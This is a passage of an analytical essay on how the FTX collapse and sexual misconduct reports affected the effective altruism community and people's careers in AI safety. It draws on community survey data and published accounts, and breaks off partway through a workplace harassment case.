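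The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, similarly said it would return a much larger sum, $1.25 million, on moral grounds, according to a copy of its notice on Longterm Wiki. It continued its research. Oliver Habryka also stayed in AI safety, though his trust in the communities fell further after FTX.

It is much harder to find a named person who lost trust because of FTX and then gave up AI safety altogether than one who lost funding. There may have been few such people, or they may have left without writing about it. Someone who needs a new grant has good reason to describe what happened.

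Donors' behaviour gives some indirect evidence of how much trust was lost. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a 2023 forum post, collected reports from people raising money for Effective Ventures' projects. A couple of large donors had become more cautious about funding movement-building, a few gave more to help replace FTX's money, and most had hardly changed. The post's best guess was that fundraising for particular causes had barely suffered. If so, AI safety groups lost FTX's money without losing many other donors' confidence, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

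### Students who might never have started

Rethink Priorities, the research organisation where Holly Elmore once worked, asked university students about effective altruism between November 2022 and February 2023. Most had never come across it. Of the 233 who had, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what effective altruism meant or where they had heard of it, according to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*. (The post first gave 18, and its author corrected the figure after a reader's comment, because five of those students had not encountered effective altruism before.)

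Rethink Priorities also surveyed the American public before and after the collapse. About 99% of the people who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX, and their attitudes stayed positive or even improved. Attitudes were much worse among people who knew about both, by around 1.5 standard deviations, though the estimate is uncertain. FTX therefore seems to have seriously damaged effective altruism's reputation among the few people who connected the two.

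One reader objected that the questions would miss most of the harm. A student who first heard of effective altruism in a philosophy class and thought less of it after FTX would answer "a philosophy class". The surveys also came before Bankman-Fried's trial. They covered students and the general public, whereas AI safety had drawn heavily on a few elite universities and on people with friends in the movement. Another reader asked for a survey of machine learning researchers and the Bay Area technology scene, and was told that nobody seemed to be planning one. The post itself repeats claims that FTX had unusually alarmed people in policy work.

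In May 2023, CEA asked some university group organisers how worried they were about their group's reputation on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX. Both said they had seen no effect, though one thought the autumn might be different. Other organisers had a harder time. At one university, a club withdrew from a joint event after its members raised concerns about effective altruism, and it didn't tell the organisers what the concerns were. About 200 people visited the same organisers' stall at a clubs fair, and one of them came to attack the movement.

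In the Netherlands, about 291 people finished university introductory courses on effective altruism in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. Organisers there described far less interest in effective altruism programmes but a lot of interest in AI safety programmes, which these figures exclude. The fall therefore doesn't measure a loss of recruits to AI safety. It may partly reflect a better route for students worried about AI, who could now go directly to an AI safety course. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, so public interest in AI grew during the same months that effective altruism became awkward to discuss.

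Recruitment had depended on FTX's money as well as on the movement's reputation. The Future Fund had promised up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer programme in AI safety for as many as 100 students, and $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship for talented high school students. A student who did not enter the field in 2023 might have disliked what she read about Bankman-Fried, or might never have heard of a programme that had lost its funder.

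### Why the two causes are hard to separate

People lost funding and trust in the same week, and often the same people lost both. In one post, Markus reported losing a year's funding and called on effective altruist organisations to re-examine how carefully they supervised themselves. He was relieved that slow Belgian paperwork had kept FTX's money out of his accounts. If he had taken a commercial job that winter, a career record would show the job but not whether he left because of lost funding or lost trust.

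Losing funding and losing trust could also each lead to the other. A researcher who had stopped trusting the movement's leaders might not apply to another of its funders, and would then appear to have left for lack of a grant. Someone who applied and was turned down might lose trust in a community that had urged people to take risks but could not support them afterwards. If asked later, he might sincerely remember that loss of trust as the reason he left.

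A fairer test would compare people who depended on FTX grants with people in similar jobs whose salaries came from elsewhere. Both groups read the same news, so a higher rate of exit among the FTX grantees would point to lost funding as the cause, while a rise in exits from both groups would be consistent with a loss of trust. The comparison would also have to match people by experience, because regrantors had deliberately backed many newcomers, who may be more likely than established researchers to leave a field for reasons unrelated to FTX.

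## What community members said they did after the scandals

Most members of effective altruism never held an FTX grant or published an account of leaving. The best record of what they did comes from Rethink Priorities, which surveys the movement every two years or so. It had a survey open when FTX failed, added questions about the crisis within weeks, and a year later asked people what they had stopped doing. The respondents include people who work on malaria or farm animals as well as AI, and the surveys were not designed to cover the rationalist community.

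| When people answered | Respondents | How they heard about it | Average satisfaction with the community (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October to December 2022 | 3,567 | Newsletter, social media, EA Forum, local groups | 7.16 overall, 6.99 after 7 November |
| December 2022 (extra questions on FTX) | 1,312 | The main survey, or a separate link for people who had already finished it | About half a point below what people remembered from before FTX |
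| 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024 | 398 | Email to earlier respondents, and a post on the EA Forum | 6.77 |
| From 9 December 2024 | 2,078 | EA Forum and links that members passed on, among other channels | 7.11 |

### The survey that was open when FTX failed

Rethink Priorities wanted survey responses from anyone who considered themselves, "however loosely", an effective altruist, according to *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022). It planned to close the survey on 1 December but kept it open for another month. FTX collapsed about two weeks after the survey opened, so some people responded before the news and some after.

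Rethink Priorities compared responses from before and after 7 November, when the price of FTX's own token collapsed, and found that other dates gave the same trend. But more engaged members tend to answer surveys earlier and are also happier with the community, so average satisfaction could have fallen in November even if nobody had changed their mind. To check this, Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* tracked satisfaction day by day at each level of engagement and found that it fell at every level.

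The people who answered after 7 November gave an average of 6.99, compared with 7.26 for everyone who answered the previous survey in 2020. One reader who had worked with such scales objected to calling this fall small, because averages on them nearly always land between about 7 and 9.5, so half a point is a large part of the range people use.

### What people expected to do in December 2022

Rethink Priorities and CEA wrote the extra questions about FTX, which received 1,012 responses through the main survey and 300 through a separate form. Of the people invited to answer them in the main survey, 80.1% agreed, compared with 83.1% who agreed to answer a different set of optional questions before FTX collapsed. The small difference suggests that few people avoided the questions because they were about FTX.

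Thirty-eight per cent said the crisis had made them less likely to associate publicly with effective altruism. Thirty-one per cent had lost substantial trust in its public figures or leaders, other than staff of FTX and Alameda. A reader of *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* was shocked that so many had lost trust, but thought some good might come of it if members deferred less to particular people and formed their own views.

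Respondents were much more worried about the movement's institutions than about its ideas. The crisis had given 58% of them concerns about central organisations such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, and 55% had concerns about the community and its norms. Only 25% had new concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy, while 66% disagreed that they had any. Someone who had lost confidence in the organisations or the community might stop going to conferences and still think that AI could kill everyone. This gives some support to the view that people stopped using the movement's name but continued its work, although in December 2022 most respondents were still describing what they felt or expected to do rather than what they had done.

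Thirty-nine per cent of respondents wanted the community to look very different as a result of the crisis, and 42% did not. More thought the community had responded well so far (47%) than badly (21%). Thirteen per cent said the crisis had substantially harmed their mental health in the short term.

### What they had done a year later

The follow-up survey ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024, a few weeks after the OpenAI board crisis. Rethink Priorities announced it on the EA Forum and emailed people who had agreed to further surveys. It kept the survey small to avoid tiring people before the next full one. In total, 398 people answered.

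Their average satisfaction fell from 6.99 to 6.77 in a year, a drop of 0.22 points with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.41. Among the few people Rethink Priorities could match across both surveys, it fell by 0.41 points, with a range of almost zero to 0.86.

Yet respondents remembered being even less satisfied shortly after the FTX collapse than they were at the time of the later survey. Those who answered both surveys had given an average satisfaction of 7.4 in late 2022, but a year later they recalled it as 6.9. They may have misremembered, but Rethink Priorities thought it plausible that they were recalling a low point in the months after December 2022, when more of the story had come out, and that satisfaction had partly recovered since.

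Over the previous year, 39% of respondents had become less engaged with effective altruism and 29% more engaged, while 31% reported no change. Rethink Priorities also asked whether they had stopped doing any of seven things, and one person could report several changes. The numbers in the last column are the percentages multiplied by the 398 respondents.

| What people said they had stopped doing | Share | Approximate number of people |
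|---|---|---|
| Saying "EA", while still promoting EA projects or ideas | 31% | 123 |
| Promoting EA, temporarily | 15% | 60 |
| Using EA's online spaces | 6.8% | 27 |
| Promoting EA ideas or projects, permanently | 6.3% | 25 |
| Attending EA events | 5.5% | 22 |
| Working on any EA projects | 4.3% | 17 |
| Donating to EA projects | 2.5% | 10 |

About seven people had stopped using the name "effective altruism" for every one who had stopped working on the movement's projects. People at every level of satisfaction with the community had dropped the name, including many who were otherwise content, whereas most of the other changes were common only among people who rated the community below the middle of the scale. Rethink Priorities suggested that someone fully committed to effective altruism might still think it unwise to promote it while newspapers were attacking it. One commenter compared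 people who had dropped the name to cryptocurrency promoters, who had gone quiet when prices slumped and started talking again when prices rose.

People who reported one of the more serious changes, such as giving up events, tended to report others too. Those who had dropped the name were, if anything, slightly less likely to report these changes, but this is partly due to the wording. The first row includes only people who still promoted the movement's projects or ideas, so it excludes anyone who dropped the name and then permanently stopped promoting them. The result therefore doesn't rule out that dropping the name leads to leaving. Only repeated surveys of the same people could show how many dropped the name and later left.

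None of the seven questions was about AI safety work. The closest was "working on any EA projects", but it would misclassify people in both directions. An alignment researcher who kept her job but no longer considered it an effective altruist project could say she had stopped, while a colleague who left AI safety to work on malaria for an effective altruist charity would not. People who had never worked on such a project also couldn't stop, so if only half of the 398 had been working on one, the 17 who stopped would be 8.5% of those who could have.

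### How many people the follow-up could have missed

Rethink Priorities warned that its figures for changes in behaviour might be too optimistic, because people who had largely left the community would presumably be much less likely to answer. It was less sure whether its satisfaction figures were too high or too low, because unhappy members might ignore a survey or be especially keen to fill it in and complain.

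One reader thought the answers showed that unhappy people were missing from the survey. Between late 2022 and late 2023, fewer people gave the community a 9 or 10 and more gave it a 3, 4 or 5. If opinion had worsened, there should also have been more 1s and 2s, but the number of 2s hardly changed and almost nobody gave a 1. The reader proposed estimating how many people were missing by assuming that the lowest scores had risen as much as the scores just above them. Rethink Priorities liked the idea but thought the sample was too small, since so few people had chosen the lowest scores in either survey.

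Pollsters usually correct a skewed sample by reweighting it to match census data, but there is no census of effective altruists. In the comments on *Announcing EA Survey 2022*, a reader suggested finding effective altruists by polling the general public. Rethink Priorities had already polled about 6,000 Americans for another purpose. Around 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and between one and three seemed to have any real engagement with it.

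A short calculation shows how much the people missing from the survey could affect its results. Let *p* be the share of respondents who say they stopped doing something, and *t* the true share in the whole community. Suppose that people who stopped are *r* times as likely as everyone else to answer the survey, so an *r* of 0.5 means they are half as likely.

For every 100 answers that the survey would get with equal response rates, 100*t* would come from people who stopped and 100(1 − *t*) from the others. The first group's lower response rate reduces its answers to 100*rt*. The share that shows up in the results is therefore

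*p* = *rt* / (*rt* + 1 − *t*),

and solving for the true share gives

*t* = *p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)).

The table applies this to people who stopped working on any EA projects and to people who stopped attending events. The values of *r* are illustrative because nobody has measured the real value.

| Response rate of people who stopped, relative to others (*r*) | True share who stopped EA projects (4.3% reported) | True share who stopped attending events (5.5% reported) |
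|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely to answer) | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 (half as likely) | about 8% | about 10% |
| 0.2 (a fifth as likely) | about 18% | about 23% |

The last row could describe a community of 10,000 people, of whom 1,834 have stopped working on its projects. If 10% of the others answer the survey but only 2% of those who stopped do, there would be about 817 responses from the first group and 37 from the second. The survey would then find that 4.3% had stopped, less than a quarter of the true 18.3%.

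The survey could also have overestimated the share. If people who had left were twice as likely to answer because they had something to say, the true share would be only about 2%. That seems unlikely for this survey, which went mainly to people who had volunteered to answer more questions and to readers of the EA Forum. Even with equal response rates, the true share could plausibly be between about 3% and 7%, because the result depends on only 17 people.

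The 31% figure for people who had stopped saying "EA" should need only a small correction for non-response. These people said they still promoted the movement's projects or ideas, so they had no obvious reason to ignore its surveys. Non-response therefore makes exits much harder to measure than disaffiliation.

Some figures do not depend on who answers a survey. One reader of the follow-up pointed out that effective altruism's newsletter had been gaining subscribers for two years before FTX collapsed and had lost a few since. Traffic to the movement's introductory web page was at its lowest since records began in 2017, and fewer people were donating through EA Funds. The reader thought these figures were worse than they looked, because the boom in public interest in AI should have been drawing people to effective altruism. But the figures measure the movement's appeal and, like enrolment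 in the Dutch introductory courses, could fall without any loss to AI safety.

### Why people were dissatisfied

Rethink Priorities invited everyone in the follow-up, regardless of how satisfied they were, to list any reasons they had for low satisfaction and sort them by importance. It received comments from 304 people and coded each comment under every theme that applied. The table shows the share of these 304 people who named each reason as very important.

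| Reason | Share of people who commented |
|---|---|
| How the movement ranks causes | 22% |
| Leadership | 20% |
| Justice, equity, inclusion and diversity | 19% |
| Scandals of any kind | 18% |
| – FTX | 13% |
| – The OpenAI board crisis | 4% |
| – Harassment | 3% |
| – Nonlinear, an organisation accused of mistreating its employees | 1% |
| Too much focus on AI, existential risk or the long-term future | 16% |

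These are shares of the people who wrote a comment, not of the whole community. Commenters were on average 1.15 points less satisfied than people who did not comment. About 40 people named FTX as very important, about 12 named OpenAI, nine named harassment and three named Nonlinear. Rethink Priorities thought recent events were probably fresher in people's minds, which would have increased mentions of OpenAI more than the others.

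The figure for harassment is probably too low as a measure of how many people cared about it. Complaints about sexism, or about the way the community responded to them, went under justice and diversity. That theme came first once less important reasons were included, with 38% of comments mentioning it. (A small number of those comments complained that the community paid too much attention to diversity.)

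Rethink Priorities was running a separate survey on harassment and gender for CEA at the same time, according to *Announcing surveys on community health causes and harassment*. CEA's community health team had also done about 40 interviews and analysed survey data for a project on gender in 2023. *EA sexual harassment*, which doubted that the movement was worse than others, reports looking for published results from that project and finding none.

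Respondents cited FTX more than any other scandal, but it did not dominate their answers. Concerns about causes, diversity and elitism predated all the scandals, so it is unclear why they would have made people less satisfied in 2023 than before. Rethink Priorities suggested in the comments that members had long assumed the central organisations knew what they were doing, and became more receptive to other criticisms once FTX had damaged that faith. If so, someone who blamed the movement's choice of causes in 2023 might have tolerated it without FTX, and counting only the people who named FTX would understate the scandal's influence.

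The survey could also overstate the scandals' effect on behaviour. A reader who expected scandals to stand out among the reasons given by people who had changed their behaviour asked Rethink Priorities to look at that group separately. Scandals did not stand out, as the group was more likely to mention most of the themes. Rethink Priorities had also asked people why they were dissatisfied, not why they had stopped attending events or working on projects.

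About 68% of the people who objected to the ranking of causes thought there was too much emphasis on AI, existential risk or the long-term future, and many of the others wanted more for animals or global health. If people like these left effective altruism, AI safety probably lost few researchers directly, though it may have lost some goodwill and future recruits.

### Women, the most engaged, and people worried about AI

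Rethink Priorities usually compares men with everyone else, because too few respondents are non-binary or describe their gender another way for separate analysis. In December 2022, women and non-binary respondents were more worried than men about the community's norms and more likely to want major changes to the community. They were no more likely to say they would publicly distance themselves from it, and Rethink Priorities found that satisfaction had dropped by a similar amount in both groups.

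A year later, women and non-binary respondents were more likely to mention diversity and too much focus on AI, while men were more likely to mention scandals and leadership. Men did not necessarily care more about misconduct. A complaint about FTX was certain to be counted as a complaint about scandals, but a complaint about sexism might not have been, even if a scandal had prompted it.

The surveys offer a rough test of whether women left at a higher rate than men. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss grouped people by the year they joined and compared each group's gender make-up across successive surveys. If women were dropping out faster, the share of men in each group should have risen over time, but they found no consistent or significant rise. The 2022 survey closed about a month before TIME published its article on sexual harassment, so this result cannot show how women reacted to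 the article.

Women made up 29.3% of respondents in 2022 and 26.3% in 2024. Some women may have left in between, the movement may have recruited fewer, or fewer may have answered the survey. Men were more satisfied than other respondents by 0.38 points in 2022, before the harassment reports, and by 0.37 points in 2024. This similarity is compatible with the unhappiest women having left.

The most engaged members reacted more strongly to the scandals than casual ones. In December 2022 they worried more about the central organisations and their leaders, though less about the movement's philosophy. Just after the collapse they were more satisfied than moderately engaged members, but by the follow-up their satisfaction had dropped to about the same level. Their most common complaints were then about leadership and scandals. This could matter for AI safety because the most engaged members were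 more likely to be working full time on one of the movement's causes.

No published breakdown covers people who work on AI safety. The closest substitute is a survey question about how much priority the movement should give each cause. In December 2022, respondents who favoured long-term causes, which include AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear security, were less worried by the crisis on every measure. They trusted the main organisations more and were less likely to say they would avoid publicly associating with effective altruism. In the 2022 survey as a whole, they were more likely to expect to stay in the community.

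This suggests that the scandals drove away fewer people who cared about AI than people who cared about global poverty. The evidence is indirect, though. People can give AI risk the highest priority on a questionnaire without working in AI safety, and the questionnaire may have missed safety researchers who resigned over FTX but would have rated AI just as highly.

### The 2024 survey

The next full survey opened in December 2024, and *Please take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) again invited people with even a loose connection to the movement. Average satisfaction was 7.11, close to 7.16 in 2022 and well above 6.77 in the follow-up. About 86% thought they would probably still be in the community in three years, compared with 84% in 2022. When asked how comfortable they felt telling others about their involvement, slightly more than half answered above the midpoint of the scale.

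Satisfaction may have largely recovered, but the rise in the average from 6.77 to 7.11 could also reflect changes in who responded. The most recent joiners were the most satisfied, with those who first got involved in 2024 averaging 7.55 and those from before 2010 averaging 6.25. People who joined after the scandals could therefore have raised the average while older members stayed as dissatisfied as before, or left. The follow-up also recruited people through fewer channels than the full surveys, so the rise partly compares different kinds of respondents.

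The number of respondents had fallen by about 42% since 2022. One reader noticed that the share of left-wing members had fallen too, and suspected that many had left because of the scandals. Rethink Priorities used email addresses and logins to look for the 2022 respondents in the new data. It could not find 77% of those who had described themselves as left-wing, 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre. The similarity of these figures counted against the reader's theory, as did the fact that many of the left-wing members it found had moved to the centre-left. The people it could not find might have left effective altruism, skipped the ten-minute questionnaire or signed in with a different address.

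*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that the members who did answer rated AI risk and global health highest, and rated AI risk higher than respondents had in 2022. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* puts the number who answered the questions on causes at roughly 1,850. Rapid progress in AI could have made existing members more concerned and attracted new ones. The rating would also have risen if people who preferred other causes had left in larger numbers, even if nobody new had started working on AI safety.

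## Reports of sexual misconduct and the careers of those who made them

Few people mentioned harassment in Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey, but women who had already left because of harassment were unlikely to respond. The best evidence about such women is what they told journalists, wrote themselves or reported to their employers. Most of those who worked in AI and have said what they did next stayed in AI, although one first spent years away from AI safety.

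### What women told TIME and Bloomberg

In February 2023, TIME published the accounts of seven women connected to effective altruism, who described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Its reporter interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. She checked the women's accounts against messages from the time and with people the women had told soon afterwards. Much of the alleged abuse happened in the Bay Area, but the women also described incidents in three other states and abroad.

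The women thought the movement itself was partly to blame. Most of its members were men, and members in the Bay Area often worked, lived and slept with one another. Many were polyamorous, meaning they had several partners with everyone's agreement. Several women said this encouraged men who controlled career opportunities to draw younger women into unwanted relationships.

Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had volunteered at effective altruism conferences, said men at informal gatherings tried three times in one year to talk her into a polyamorous relationship. In November 2022 she wrote on the EA Forum that the culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most of the access to funding and opportunities. One commenter called her post bigoted against polyamorous people, another thought it made the problem harder to solve, and she took it down.

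Many of the women asked TIME not to name them because so few people and organisations controlled the jobs they wanted. One described an influential man whose role included picking promising students and steering them towards sought-after posts. He arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview and stay at his home, where she said he made an unwelcome sexual remark.

Bloomberg followed in March 2023 with interviews of eight women from the overlapping circles of rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Five alleged sexual assault or misconduct by men in those circles. The circles also included founders, investors and researchers from the Bay Area's AI companies, so a woman who accused someone could lose work as well as friends. One woman, who accused a prominent AI researcher of abuse, said she lost job offers, speaking engagements and invitations to AI events after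 she confronted him. Others told her that allegations like hers held back AI safety.

Gopalakrishnan and two other women, Sonia Joseph and Rochelle Shen, spoke to both publications, so the seven and the eight do not add up to 15 separate cases.

Shen, who used to run a group house, told Bloomberg that a woman mediating one allegation had urged her not to ruin the man's career. Two women made a similar complaint to TIME about a mediator at a shared house in San Francisco, and the two articles may concern the same dispute. That mediator told TIME that people had misrepresented her words and that she believed the women. She said she often advised against going to the police because it could be unhelpful and cause further trauma, and admitted she had not handled the disputes perfectly.

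If mediators did reason this way, they could see one person's value to the field more easily than the other's. An established researcher's papers, colleagues and job are visible to everyone. A student or newcomer who accuses him mostly has future work to lose, and if she leaves, nobody will know what that work would have been. Someone who sincerely wants to protect AI safety could therefore protect the wrong person.

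Bloomberg also described a 2018 case at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs rationalist workshops. Two people accused a volunteer there of abusing them while they were in relationships with him. A committee at the centre had looked into earlier claims against him, and it circulated a summary that largely cleared him and praised him as an ally of the centre's goals. After an outcry, the centre apologised, disbanded the committee and banned him from its events.

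### The resignation at Effective Ventures

Julia Wise, who handled complaints at CEA, told TIME that there had been cases of sexual harassment in the community but questioned whether the movement was responsible for them. Some of the men had attended one event years earlier and had little to do with effective altruism. In an August 2022 forum post, she had written that she tried to balance aims including acting against bad behaviour, giving people a second or third chance, and not letting men feel that one slip would ruin their lives. She preferred to restrict people privately because this would damage a man's reputation less if the complaint was unfounded.

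Shortly after TIME's article appeared, Wise told the board of EV UK, the British arm of Effective Ventures, that the man in the job interview story was one of its members, Owen Cotton-Barratt. The incident was more than five years old, and the woman had reported it to Wise in 2021. Cotton-Barratt left the board on 11 February 2023 and published an apology. He wrote that he had suggested the woman as a candidate but had no part in the hiring decision. He said he had thought of the two of them as friends who were experimenting with being unusually frank, and had failed to see how much his standing in the community affected her. He also mentioned four other times he had told someone he was attracted to them and regretted it.

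The British and American boards of Effective Ventures (EV) hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate, and published their conclusions in 2024. They found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that this had upset several of them. They also found that in at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman after she had asked him to stop. He said this finding confused him. Some of his advances came after Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate.

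The boards banned him from their activities for two years from the date of his resignation and required him to take training on sexual misconduct. He accepted the restrictions and called the overall picture broadly accurate.

The boards also found mistakes in how CEA had handled the complaints. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, had no clear rule about when to tell the boards, and worked with few checks on her decisions. The boards had no clear evidence that the friendship had biased her, but thought the appearance of bias undermined her inquiry. She apologised and wrote that she should have asked the women's permission to consult a colleague or hand the case over.

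The findings show a weakness in private restrictions, which rely on the few people who know about a complaint to realise what else the man is doing. Wise had told two board members of EV's charities about some of her concerns, but had not thought through what it meant that Cotton-Barratt was on a board himself. A critic on the EA Forum pointed out that his work in those years involved advising funders, hiring junior researchers and hosting residential workshops, which gave him continuing influence over newcomers.

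Some commenters defended him. One said his advice had helped her resist manipulation by other people, and she thought banning him earlier would have made the community less safe for her. Another commenter replied that such tributes would discourage women from reporting well-liked men.

The case shows that a man with influence over jobs and money made unwelcome advances to women who had less. EV protected the women's anonymity and did not report what became of their careers, so readers cannot tell from this case whether any of them left AI safety.

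### Lucretia's account

The AI researcher who writes as Lucretia was one of the women who spoke to TIME. In a 2023 post on the EA Forum, she wrote that her career in AI alignment had been "needlessly encumbered", first by a man's abuse and later by people's reactions when she reported it.

She was an undergraduate when she met the man, whom she calls Ratrick Bayesman because she fears retaliation for naming him. By her account, he was an AI safety researcher who followed "red pill" ideology and learned from it to treat a woman's refusal as something to overcome. She says he used effective altruism conferences and parties to find followers and women, abused her sexually, and persuaded her that her distress was a sign of mental illness. She also says he denied wrongdoing.

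Her experiences with his circle were so bad that she "left EA/AI safety completely for a long time". She had come to associate the field's aim of controlling advanced AI with his obsession with controlling women, and she began to sympathise with the AI. She now thinks the association was unfair to the field, but it took her years to get rid of it. She later returned to AI safety.

Lucretia blames some of the delay on not having the right concepts. She draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of "hermeneutical injustice", in which a person cannot make sense of her own experience because the people around her have no shared words for it, as happened to women before anyone coined the term "sexual harassment". Lucretia had spent most of her life among men, and says she did not recognise what was happening to her as abuse. She thinks closer friendships with women would have helped her see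 it sooner.

Her second setback came after she started working in AI. She learned that Bayesman was helping to run a large shared house with young women in it, and she reported him to the residents. She expected something like a conversation with a company's management. Instead, she says, he told influential AI researchers that she was vindictive and had mental health problems, and he paid a self-described "EA coach" who investigated and declared him innocent. A few alignment researchers wrote a document speculating that she was mentally ill or exaggerating.

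The woman who ran the house with him took Lucretia's side and, by Lucretia's account, lost tens of thousands of dollars as a result. Residents encouraged others to move out or withhold rent and threatened to spread rumours about the woman to investors, so she stopped raising money for her company. Other women who watched this could see that they might be harmed in similar ways if they supported someone who complained.

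Lucretia had flashbacks and panic attacks, and became afraid of conferences and networking events in the Bay Area. By the time she wrote her post, she had spent about 15 months on the problem of sexual abuse, and acknowledged that writing about it was taking time from her research. But she had found a safe and welcoming AI research community in a different city, and wrote that she intended to "stay and thrive". She thought she might have gone into another field if she had been a little less passionate about AI.

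Her account is the clearest first-person evidence here that misconduct can lead someone to leave AI safety. It is one person's recollection, and it cannot show how far her research would have progressed without the misconduct. She also writes that similar experiences led "some of us" to leave the field, and that most of the victims she had met or heard of had left the Bay Area for good. She gives no numbers, and leaving the Bay Area does not necessarily end a career in AI.

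### How a career can suffer without anyone losing a job

In the comments, Lucretia used a hypothetical example to explain why company rules offer women so little protection. Alice, an engineer at a small AI company, shares a house with three men from a large one. Their parties bring her valuable contacts, but one of the men keeps coming into her room. Her friend Bertha objects when an investor makes advances to a 19-year-old intern at a party, then finds she is unwelcome and stops visiting. Another friend, Charlotte, leaves Silicon Valley after one of the men assaults her. Alice eventually moves out.

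No employer has dismissed any of these women, and their employment records might show nothing unusual for a year or more. But they have lost touch with people who could have recommended them for their next jobs, while the men keep making contacts. Lucretia says this happens "all the time", though again she does not say how many cases she knows of.

Lucretia compares Silicon Valley to the performing arts, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has called a "borderless workplace" where a few powerful people can affect everyone's chances. A woman may need the goodwill of a man at one AI company to get a job at another he has invested in. Lucretia wanted the leading companies and investors to declare publicly that they would not accept harassment at houses and events where people in the industry did business.

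A commenter doubted that an employer should have to investigate what its staff did in their free time, since nobody expects this of a grocery store. He thought a company did have a duty if an employee was informally recruiting for it at a party and assaulted the person he was trying to recruit, because the company stood to gain from the employee's presence. He found it hard to decide the many cases between that one and an assault by someone attending purely as a guest. He also warned that a statement without penalties would change little.

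Legal costs are another obstacle for women who want to name an abuser. Lucretia says a lawsuit can cost up to about $250,000, and that many victims fear the man would sue them for defamation. A lawyer in the comments suggested that a fund promise to pay the defence costs of selected women. He expected few men to sue someone whose legal bills were covered, because a trial would publicise the allegation and could force the men to hand over documents. The promise might therefore cost much less than the lawsuits it prevented.

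### What the other women did next

TIME reported that Gopalakrishnan once considered herself an effective altruist. A month later, Bloomberg described her as an AI researcher at Google Brain. She had distanced herself from the movement but still worked in AI. Neither report describes her as an AI safety researcher, so it would be wrong to count her as someone who left AI safety.

Joseph told TIME that she had moved away from effective altruism partly because of its treatment of women. She said that in 2018, at the start of her career in AI research, she had dinner with a prominent man in the field who was nearly twice her age. She said she had sensed that he was grooming her. A month later, Bloomberg reported that she had moved to Canada, where she was still working in AI and trying to build a healthier environment for research.

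The women whose later work is public are probably not typical of those who experienced misconduct. Someone who speaks to a national magazine under her own name may be more determined than most, or have a job that does not depend on the people she criticises. A woman who experienced misconduct during one summer in Berkeley and then quietly became a web developer would have less reason to come forward and more to lose.

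### Was harassment more common than elsewhere?

Under Lucretia's post, one man wrote that effective altruism was the only community he had belonged to where he felt he had to warn newcomers about sexism and abuse. A woman replied that she worried less about men in the movement than about men in general. She pointed out that fewer than 7% of the movement's members lived in the city at the centre of most of the stories, and feared that exaggerated warnings would put women off joining.

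Lucretia agreed that the Bay Area was the better first explanation. She wrote that her own case was more about being a woman in AI than about being a woman in effective altruism. But the movement was the most powerful subculture in her part of AI, so she could not completely separate the two.

People disagreed partly because they were making different comparisons. The woman who objected to the warning compared effective altruists in technology with other people in technology. Another commenter thought a newcomer would care more about how the movement compared with society as a whole, or with people of the same age. Effective altruists could behave better than other men in Silicon Valley and still belong to social circles where harassment was unusually common.

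Base rates can also mislead people about a particular accusation. At the San Francisco house in TIME's article, residents discussed an allegation against one of its leaders in a shared document. (He denied it.) One resident estimated that 1 to 10% of people had committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, which meant that the chance of living with at least one such person was between 27% and 96%. If a share *p* of people have done something and a house has *n* residents chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them has done it is

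1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The resident's figures fit a house of about 31 people. The arithmetic is right, but it ignores the accusation. The residents needed to know how likely it was that this man had done it, given that a woman had accused him. Suppose the chance was 5% beforehand, and a man who has committed an assault is 20 times as likely to face such an accusation as a man who has not. The odds rise from 1:19 to 20:19, a probability of slightly over 50%. These inputs are made up, but they show how much a single report can matter even when the base rate is low.

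Nobody can calculate a rate of harassment from the complaints CEA received. Wise told TIME that she had dealt with about 20 a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. More than 6,000 people attended the movement's main conferences in 2022. If 30% of them were women, 20 complaints would be about one for every 90 women. If victims reported only one incident in ten, there would have been about one incident for every nine women. These figures assume that every complaint came from a woman at a conference and concerned harassment, which is certainly untrue.

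Readers of the Bloomberg article disagreed about what to infer from the cases journalists had found. One argued that these cases were probably a small part of the total, since many victims tell nobody, or tell only a therapist, and others do not want strangers on a forum to dissect their story. A woman who enjoyed the community replied that several of the cases were years old, that they had more to do with rationalists than with effective altruists, and that organisations had already acted on some of them. She added that a reporter can find several true and terrible stories in any large group, whether or not that group is worse than others.

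A survey could help settle this if it asked women in the movement and women of similar age in technology companies or universities the same questions about the same period. It would also have to ask about parties and shared houses, because an ordinary workplace survey would miss much of what Lucretia and the women in TIME described. CEA's 2023 research on gender, apparently unpublished, might have provided a first figure. On the evidence so far, serious misconduct happened and some organisations handled it badly, but it is not known whether misconduct was more common than in comparable places.

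### The harassment case at CEA

Fran organised effective altruism's main conferences at CEA, which had about 50 staff. In the summer of 2024 she survived a rape unconnected to her work or the movement. That November a colleague she calls Riley sent a long document to HR, the chief executive, his own manager and two other colleagues. She writes in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* that the document included a sexualised description of the assault, speculation about her mental health, and remarks about the two times he had asked her out. At least 11 people at CEA eventually had access to it.

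Nobody told her officially, but one of the recipients described it to her in private and asked her not to tell HR. Fran contacted CEA's community health team, which tried to intervene until CEA told it that HR would handle the matter. About nine months passed without any action to protect her. She avoided the cafeteria, often froze when she saw Riley, and found her trauma symptoms getting worse.

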